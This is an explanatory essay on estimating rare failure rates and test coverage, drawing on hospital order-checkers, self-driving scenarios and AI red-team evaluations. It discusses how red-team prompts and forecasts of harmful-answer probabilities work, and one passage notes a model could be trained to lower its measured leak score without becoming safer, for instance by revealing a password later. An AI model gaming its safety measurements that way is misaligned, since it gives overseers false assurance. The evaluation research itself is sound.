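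The most demanding comparison uses very small language models. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton ran more than four billion random inputs through models with one, two and four layers, and counted how often each possible token was the top prediction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses these counts to test several estimators on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Even these counts are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should be the top prediction about four times in four billion inputs, and a count of four gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 for the expected count.

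The estimators failed in different ways. Two methods that use importance sampling on the input text often found no input that produced the token, so they estimated its probability as exactly zero. A third method, which recombines pieces of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method runs a version of subset simulation on the internal activity. Its estimates were centred closer to the true values, but their errors varied more from token to token.

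Which method wins depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. One common score, for a true probability q and an estimate p, is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. By this score, the method that overestimates did better than subset simulation. When both errors counted about equally, subset simulation did better on the one-layer and four-layer models. An estimate of zero makes the score infinite, so the researchers added a small constant to keep the penalty large but finite.

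A hospital deciding whether a checker is safe enough to install might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates the failure rate. But that method could mislead a hospital choosing between two checkers, because its estimate may be twice the true rate for one and twenty times the true rate for the other.

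## What does it prove when the system passes?

Suppose the developers repair the order-checker after it missed 20 of the 200 injected orders. The testers collect 200 new orders with the dangerous pair, and the checker flags every one. Its real failure rate could still be above zero. A checker that misses one pair in 1,000 would pass this test about 82% of the time.

### The rule of three

If the checker misses a share p of such orders, and the orders are independent trials, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the failure rate at which a perfect score would be a 5% fluke:

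(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can rule out only death rates above 3%, with 95% confidence.

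For the order-checker, the bound on the conditional failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. One order in 10,000 contains the pair, so the checker misses at most 1.5 pairs per million orders. To get the same bound from random orders, the hospital would need 3/0.0000015, or two million orders, because only about 200 of them would contain the pair.

The bound of 1.5 per million depends on the figure of one in 10,000 being accurate and on the 200 orders resembling real ones. Suppose that 5% of real pairs list one drug under a foreign brand name, and that the testers' search of the records found only domestic names. The checker could then miss all of those pairs and still get a perfect score. If the testers chose unusually hard orders instead, the true rate is probably well below the bound.

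These bounds become too pessimistic when testers add them. Suppose the checker passes 200 orders for each of ten dangerous pairs, all equally common. Adding the ten bounds gives 15 missed orders per million. But the chance of passing all 2,000 orders depends on the sum of the ten failure rates, and it falls to 5% when that sum reaches 1.5%. The correct bound for all ten pairs together is therefore 1.5 missed orders per million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounding and proposes a different formula for comparing risks.

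The rule of three also ignores what the hospital knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use such knowledge, because deliberately cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions later. If experience with similar checkers provides as much evidence as 99 earlier passes, the bound falls from 1.5% to 1.0%, though the figure of 99 is hard to justify.

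### Why near-duplicates count for less

Suppose the testers made the 200 orders from ten real ones, creating 20 variants of each by changing the patient's age and the dose. If the checker always treats the 20 variants of an order alike, the test has only ten trials, and the 95% bound is 26% instead of 1.5%.

Usually the variants are similar but not identical in difficulty. Statisticians then estimate the effective number of trials as

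n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of variants per original and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the 200 orders count as about 69, and the rule of three gives 4.3%. This is a rough correction. A fuller model, in which the failure rate varies from one original to the next, gives about 2.7%.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on faults in industrial equipment, shows how large the effect can be. Its roughly 5,180 questions come from 118 expert rules. The paper estimates ρ at about 0.9, which would make the questions worth about 130 independent ones. That number looks too low, because the paper also reports that a typical model's accuracy varies between rules with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. This fits a ρ of 0.2 to 0.25, or roughly 400 to 550 independent questions. Either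 way, the test is much less precise than its size suggests. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) finds the same kind of overcounting in widely used tests of language models.

Correcting for dependence requires data from several sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the usual corrections are unreliable when a test has only a few sources, and that a single source gives no information about how sources differ. If all 200 orders come from one hospital, no calculation on them can show how well the checker would perform at other hospitals.

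The test equipment can make results dependent too. Suppose a bug in the test program records an alarm for every order, whatever the checker does. After the first pass, every later pass is certain. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes such cases with two numbers, the system's failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if λ = x. If λ = 1, every test repeats the first result, so the system passes all of them with probability 1 − x, however many there are.

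Salako and Zhao use the example of a nuclear power station's protection system, with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, about 46,000 passes give 99% confidence that the system meets the target. They then consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated, and who makes the most pessimistic assumption about which systems produce correlated results. With more passes, this assessor's confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. Even a good system should fail at some point, so an extremely long run of passes starts to suggest that the test can't detect a failure. This is a worst case, and a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that assuming independence sometimes makes almost no difference.

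### How far should a clean result move belief?

A bound doesn't tell a regulator how much to change its mind. In July 2026, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for tests of language models. The calculation compares two hypotheses: the model gives harmful answers at an unacceptable rate p, or at an acceptable rate, usually set at half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

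Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.07, which lowers a 50% probability to about 7%. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 43%. A model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

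The table shows how many independent prompts a tester must run, all without a harmful answer, to reduce the odds by a given factor.

| Unacceptable rate | Odds divided by 2 | Odds divided by 10 | Odds divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The stakes determine how much a pass must lower the odds that the system is unsafe. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs a pass to divide those odds by 100.

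Kaur assumes that 100,000 prompts is the largest feasible test and that a result must at least halve the odds to be informative. If p is below about 1 in 72,000, even a perfect result on that test can't halve the odds. At 1 in 100,000, for example, 100,000 clean prompts lower a 50% suspicion only to 38%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has good figures. But if one is, more prompts won't settle the matter, and developers need other kinds of evidence.

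Kaur also finds that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer if the unacceptable rate is above about 1 in 750. If that rate is 1 in 100, an unsafe model should give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful answer is evidence that the model is acceptable.

### Tests that safe and unsafe systems both fail

A red team that adapts its attacks can produce much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.11, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine.

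If the team breaks 90% of both, the ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and its failure to break a model isn't evidence either way. This can happen if the grader counts any mildly rude sentence as a failure, since a persistent attacker can get one from almost any model. In the hospital, it would happen if the test orders were so garbled that no checker could read them. A good checker and a bad one would both miss most of these orders, and either might catch a few by luck.

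If the second team's rates are 90% and 85%, five of its failed campaigns together give a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. Measuring the attack success rate on only one kind of model can't reveal this difference, and comparing such rates between systems has separate problems.

To measure how often a procedure breaks unsafe systems, testers need to try it on a system they know is unsafe. The hospital could run its 200 orders through a checker with the interaction deleted from its drug list. That would also expose a test program that records an alarm every time. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that a system is acceptable.

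An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each to the previous answer, has made one attempt, and counting it as 100 trials greatly exaggerates the evidence. Even when the prompts are fixed, published results can be unclear about what was counted. Kaur cites a 2023 report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The company drew five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

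### Does Kaur's boundary hold?

The boundary depends partly on comparing the model with one that is half as dangerous, but comparing it with a perfectly safe model would halve the number of prompts needed and move the boundary only to about 1 in 144,000. A more important simplification is that the calculation considers just two failure rates. Before a test, it might be plausible that a model fails on one request in 20, and 520 prompts without a failure practically rule that out. A small test can therefore change a tester's overall opinion a great deal even when it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000.

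The limit of 100,000 prompts is also a choice. With ten million independent prompts, the boundary would be about 1 in 7 million. Language models can write that many, but they tend to produce variations on the same ideas, so making the prompts independent is much harder than producing enough of them.

Kaur's result applies to tests that draw cases independently and produce failures at the low rate in question. Injection avoids this limit when testers know how common a category is. The order-checker's 200 injected orders put an upper bound of 1.5 per million on missed pairs, far below Kaur's 14 per million, because the hospital could count how often the pair occurs. A company worried about an unknown kind of request to its chatbot can't count how often that request occurs.

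Kaur writes that the boundary would move if adaptive testing needed fewer trials than the usual number, which is proportional to 1/p. Some methods already do, at least for certain failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its samples where a language model tends to err, and measures error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Random sampling would need 10 to 100 million trials for that precision. Eshra and colleagues report that RareTrap, their method for estimating how often a model writes endless answers, can work with as few as 200 prompts. But RareTrap needs failures that come in degrees, such as an answer that reaches half the length limit. It would have no partial failures to use with an order-checker that either raises an alarm or doesn't. No one has yet shown comparable savings for the rare, catastrophic answers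 that concern Kaur most.

A clean result also provides no evidence of how the system handles requests unlike those in the test. Kaur compared prompts from two well-known test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

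### Forecasting from a small test

A test in which every answer was safe may still show how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues use this information to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer, because one refused query might produce a harmful answer once in a billion runs and another once in 100.

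Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. To predict how extreme, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents about 1 query in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

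In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the others from the line.

| Share of queries | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The score rises by about 0.41 with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. So in a deployment of a million queries, a model that would almost certainly have passed the test would face one that succeeds about once in 15 attempts.

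The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of values follows one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the upper tail is straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues have no proof that elicitation scores follow this pattern, so they tested the forecasts.

In one study, a model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error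 of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

Underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating. The straight line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* why the line tends to overestimate. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 value, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is on average rarer than that, so the line rises too steeply.

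In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model's word probabilities. A model could express the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

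The method can also forecast the chance that a deployment produces at least one harmful answer, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i elicits one. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to elicit a harmful answer. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

### Where the forecasts break

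Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to the billions that a popular chatbot receives in a day means extrapolating across at least six. They also drew the test and simulated deployment queries from the same set, so the results don't show what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the forecast can be far too low even without such a change. The tail may curve upwards beyond the range of the test, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test missed. If one prompt in 100 million uses a trick that defeats the model, a test of a million prompts will probably not include it, and the other prompts' scores may not reveal the risk.

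They tried the method on real messages to chatbots that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues had generated all the queries about a substance from one set of instructions, which probably made the queries more uniform than real people's messages.

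More efficient measurement can improve the scores that go into a forecast, and Angell and colleagues have used their importance-sampling estimates this way. But it can't supply a kind of query that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

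In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Rare, optimised attacks were usually absent from the test but present in the deployment. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold and made the worst leak far less likely. But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Without a safeguard against this, the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%. On the toxic messages, a gentler form of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

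The method needs deployment-sized training sets that include the rare kind of input. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. Because the score covers only the first word of the answer, the training could also teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer continuations from each of the original and retrained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the retrained version in none.

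## How do testers check that no important category is missing?

Suppose the hospital's testers have a list of 12 dangerous drug pairs, and their test set includes orders with all 12. Coverage, the share of the list that the test set contains, is then 100%. The list is complete only if it includes every dangerous pair that matters in use. If there were a 13th pair that nobody had listed, coverage would still be 100%, so testers need evidence from outside the list to judge completeness.

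Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024), in *scenario.center*, treat the two as separate quality criteria for a database of city-driving scenarios. They point out that nobody can judge whether a whole database is complete without knowing what it will be used to test. A list that is complete for testing cruise control may leave out most of what a robotaxi has to handle.

### Where the categories come from

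Testers draw categories from hazard analysis, incident records and the conditions in which the system is approved to operate. Each source has gaps, so testers usually combine them.

Failure mode and effects analysis is a common form of hazard analysis in which a team divides a process into steps and asks how each step could go wrong. The team then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to notice, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. The ranking can mislead testers who take their categories from the top, because a deadly but rare failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60 points, the same as a trivial but frequent one with scores of 2, 10 and 3.

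The team's list may also lack obvious entries. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the lists of two hospital teams in England with the hospitals' incident reports. The teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant reports from three years, 13 described a type of failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were about omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small, and staff don't report every mistake, but a team that misses the most commonly reported failure has little reason to assume it has listed the rare ones.

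Incident records include real failures that no workshop would have imagined, but they omit failures that haven't happened yet or that went unnoticed or unreported. A new type of checker has no records of its own, and the records of older checkers may not include the mistakes it tends to make.

The third source is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which car engineers designed a driving system. They list the factors in this domain and the values each can take. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 (SOTIF for short), a standard for systems that can behave dangerously even when no part is broken, also consider foreseeable misuse. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, they classify each scenario as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and try to shrink the group of unknown hazardous ones. But a car can also meet conditions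 outside its design domain, such as a sudden hailstorm, so even a complete list of the domain's conditions may miss some that occur on the road.

### Why categories must not overlap

Testers can find a total failure rate by adding up the failure rates of the categories, but the total is correct only if every event belongs to exactly one category. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the calculation for a car. For every scenario in the design domain, analysts multiply how often it occurs, how likely it is to end in a crash and how bad the crash would be, then add the results.

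Suppose that in a million hours of driving, three crashes involve a vehicle cutting in and four involve the car ahead braking. If two of these crashes involve both, there were five crashes in total, but adding the two counts gives seven. Analysts can avoid double counting by using three categories (cut-in only, braking only, and both) or by assigning each crash to whichever event began first.

Overlapping categories do no harm when testers only want to know which situations a test set contains. A gap is harder to notice than an overlap because it makes the total too low without producing a contradiction. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category formally covers whatever the named categories miss, but someone still has to estimate its rate.

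### Counting categories and combinations

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of categories with at least n test cases. With n = 1, a score of 100% means little, because even if the checker passes five orders in a category, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is 45%. Testers should choose n based on the failure rate they need to rule out, for example 300 cases to rule out rates above 1%. The same applies to lists of skills, such as the 14 driving skills in the Michigan tests of Autoware.

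Counting one factor at a time can also miss combinations. A test may include many orders with foreign brand names and many with doses in the comment box, but none with both. Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations, so ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, too many to test one by one.

Combinatorial testing covers every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these value pairs, so at least 16 tests are needed. A program that fits as many uncovered pairs as possible into each new test can cover all 720 with a few dozen tests.

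A smaller example shows how the pairs fit together. With three factors that have two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

| Test | Drug name | Where the dose is | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestic | Dose field | Day |
| 2 | Domestic | Comment box | Night |
| 3 | Foreign | Dose field | Night |
| 4 | Foreign | Comment box | Day |

These tests would expose a checker that fails whenever a foreign name comes with a dose in the comment box. They would miss a failure that also requires the night shift, because no test combines all three. The problem grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each have 7,680 combinations of three values, and 30 tests contain at most 3,600 of them, less than half.

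Testers must also divide continuous quantities into bands. If they split a gap of 10 to 40 metres into four bands and test one distance in each, they can miss a failure that occurs only between 17 and 18 metres. A single test per pair also tends to miss intermittent failures. All-pairs testing is still an efficient way to look for defects that need only one or two conditions, if those conditions are among the listed factors.

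### Measuring coverage in recorded traffic

Testers who collect scenarios from recorded driving can check their categories against the recordings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes four measures. The first shows whether the collected scenarios include all the relevant conditions of the design domain, and the other three show how much of the recorded traffic the scenarios account for. All four are percentages that can reach 100%, whereas the number of kilometres driven has no upper limit.

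For the first measure, testers give each scenario a category, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and tags, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

Tag coverage(n) = [1 / (n × number of tags × number of categories)] × Σ min(n, N(L, C)),

where the sum runs over every combination of a tag and a category. The minimum stops a combination with thousands of examples from making up for one with none.

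The researchers tried the measures on more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones had filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the car under test and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, with 18 tags. With n = 10, tag coverage was 100%. With n = 100, their counts give about 97%, but the shortfall is very uneven. In only 12 scenarios did the car change lanes with a vehicle behind it while some vehicle nearby moved to a lane on the right. A tester could not see this gap from the 97% average, so the table of counts is more useful.

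The second measure shows how much of the recorded time the scenarios account for. If M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at moment t, then

Time coverage(n) = [1 / (n × number of moments)] × Σ min(n, M(t)).

With n = 1, the result was about 75%. The rest of the time, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the figure to 100%. But so would adding "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", which don't describe what other vehicles do. A high score can therefore come from vague categories. It can also come from software that detects scenarios that didn't occur.

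The third measure is the share of relevant vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. If A is the set of relevant vehicles, such as all those within 50 metres, and B is the set of vehicles with a main part, then

Actor coverage = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

A truck that stays near the car for ten seconds but takes part in a scenario for only four counts fully here. The fourth measure gives it 0.4, because it averages over time. If Tₐ is the set of moments when vehicle a is relevant, and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that include it at moment t, then

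Actor-over-time coverage = (1/|A|) Σₐ (1/|Tₐ|) Σₜ min(1, K(a, t)).

Actor coverage reached 100% only for vehicles in the car's own lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. It fell substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind the car, because those vehicles have a main role in few of the ten categories. The drop is useful evidence that the list is incomplete, which tag coverage could not provide. However, this method can only detect missing categories for traffic that appears in the recordings. Cyclists are banned from German motorways, for example, so drone recordings of those roads can't show that a list lacks cyclists.

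De Gelder and colleagues use "completeness" in a different sense, to mean whether the data and scenarios contain all relevant details, such as the path of every vehicle. They leave measuring it to future research. They also note that adding categories accounts for more of the recorded traffic but lowers tag coverage, because many of the new categories will contain few scenarios.

### Labelling scenes automatically

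Counting the categories in a large archive requires labeling every scene. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) worked with 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from the self-driving cars of the company Nuro. They wanted to know which of 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across the car's path, each scene contained. They took the types from an American study of everyday driving. They report that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, so labeling all of them by hand would take at least 15,000 hours.

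To build the labeller, the researchers first labelled 10,000 scenes with a largely automatic tool that experts had designed. They used 8,000 of these to train a model that takes images and text as input, and kept 2,000 for testing. The trained model labelled the other 80,000 scenes. The researchers then trained SCOUT, a much smaller program, to reproduce the labels from data that the car's own software already computes. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the larger model.

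On the 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an average precision of 0.82 and an average recall of 0.79, so about 18% of the conflicts it reported were false, and it missed about 21% of the real ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. Since the researchers treated the experts' tool as correct, any mistakes that SCOUT copied from it count as successes.

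Labelling errors matter most for rare categories. Suppose that a conflict occurs in 9 of the 90,000 scenes and that a labeller wrongly reports it in one scene per 1,000. The archive will appear to contain about 100 examples, of which about 90 are false. A person can prevent this by checking every reported example of a rare type, which takes little time because there are few. Checking a random sample gives less assurance, even if it turns up no errors. Schuldes and colleagues checked 150 of their 59,253 automatically detected scenarios and found no errors, but by the rule of three, up to 2% of the full set, or nearly 1,200 scenarios, could be wrong.

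SCOUT also depends on its list of 68 types, which covers conflicts between road users and excludes cars that run off the road alone. Scenes enter the archive only if a signal in the sensor data, such as hard braking, suggests that something interesting happened. If a car passes dangerously close to a pedestrian it never detects, it might not brake, and the scene might never reach the labeller.

### Estimating the chance of something new

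Statisticians can estimate how often new types will turn up, even though they can't know what those types are. Suppose that the hospital has sorted 500 incidents with the checker into types, and that five of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next incident is of a new type at

f₁ / n = 5 / 500 = 1%,

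where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of incidents. To see why, imagine removing one incident and asking whether its type occurs among the other 499. The answer is no only for the five one-off incidents, so in 5 cases out of 500 the removed incident would have been new.

If the hospital has 100 incidents a year, it should expect about one of a new type in the coming year. The estimate doesn't show whether the missing 1% consists of one type or a hundred, or whether any of them could kill a patient.

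The method assumes that past and future incidents are independent draws from the same source. If a faulty update causes 20 incidents of one type in a week, a type that might otherwise have occurred once no longer counts as a one-off, and the estimate comes out too low. The method also fails when use changes, for instance when the hospital opens a new ward, attackers adapt, or a language model shows behaviours that were not on its developer's list at release. Testers can't apply it to injected scenarios, because they chose how often each type appears.

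The estimate also depends on how finely testers divide the types. If the hospital splits "foreign brand name" by country, it may have 40 one-off types instead of five, and the estimate rises to 8% even though the checker hasn't changed. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with motion-sensor recordings of two people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 types, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and also adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each step increased the share of recordings that fell in types with few recordings.

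Pal and colleagues define this share, the blind-spot mass, as the total probability of all types with fewer than τ examples. With still finer types and τ = 5, it reached about 95%. They also found about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that the problem is general. But they could have obtained almost any percentage by choosing broader or narrower types, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence that it is. They also calculated each type's probability from its share of the observed data, which is zero for a type that nobody has seen. The 95% therefore measures how much of the observed data belongs to types with few examples, and leaves out unseen types.

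Even when new hazards rarely appear, making them rarer can be very expensive. Suppose unknown hazards, all equally common, cause trouble on 1% of a self-driving car's trips. Finding and fixing nine of them removes 90% of the risk if there are ten in total, but fixing 100 removes only 1% if there are 10,000. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when there are many such rare hazards, a company may be unable to afford to find enough of them, even if its car handles every known hazard well. The paper therefore recommends that companies keep monitoring their cars after release.

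### Comparing the lists of two teams

Testers can estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams search separately and then comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain.

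In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards and have m in common, this capture–recapture estimate is n₁n₂/m. Statisticians often prefer Chapman's version, which works better for small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

In the example it gives 59.5.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two teams of five, with the same mix of professions, who analysed a London service on the same day. Pharmacists at the service manage patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One team brainstormed for two hours with "what if" questions and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a form of failure mode and effects analysis and found 72. Counting partial matches as half, the lists had about 23 risks in common. Chapman's formula, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, gives 190 risks, including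 about 80 that neither team found.

Deciding which risks match is difficult. For example, one team listed "Unaware of patient transport needs", and the other listed a failure to identify patients' special requirements in general. The estimate falls to about 150 if partial matches count as full matches, and rises to about 260 if they don't count at all. Listing items that aren't hazards also distorts the estimate, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows for the case where one list is complete and correct. Suppose this list has 60 hazards and the other team lists 50 items, ten of which aren't hazards. The 40 matches then give an estimate of 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, which is 25% too high.

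The more dangerous error occurs when both teams overlook the same hazards. Potts and colleagues gave both teams the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the clinic controlled. Earlier investigations had found serious problems in communication with other services, especially family doctors, but both lists largely omitted them. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety either. When teams overlook the same hazards, their lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimated total tends to be too low. If the teams have different specialities, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. If the teams in the first example had found only five hazards in common instead of 20, the estimated total would be about 211.

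Using separate teams is not enough to ensure that no important category is missing. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly independent checks of a satellite catalogue that failed together because both used the same definitions. Red teams for language models have a similar problem because their members and instructions influence which risks they cover, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a company recruits and briefs two red teams in the same way, a large overlap between their findings is weak evidence that few risks remain to be found.

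### Why people don't notice missing branches

People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list of hazards. The classic evidence is a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reprinted in *Fault Trees* (2012). They showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. The full diagram had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

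Other groups saw a shortened diagram without three of the main branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the amount that people with the full diagram had given to those branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| | "Other" with the full diagram | What "other" should have been | What people gave it |
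|---|---|---|---|
| **Students, without starting, ignition and mischief** | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| **Students, without battery, fuel and engine** | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| **Garage mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief** | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave most of the removed branches' share to the branches that remained. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged a car less likely to fail to start. People gave a branch more weight when the researchers split it into two, which is relevant to how testers divide their categories.

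Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same diagram moved about 16%. However, only 16 mechanics saw the shortened version. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the field were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

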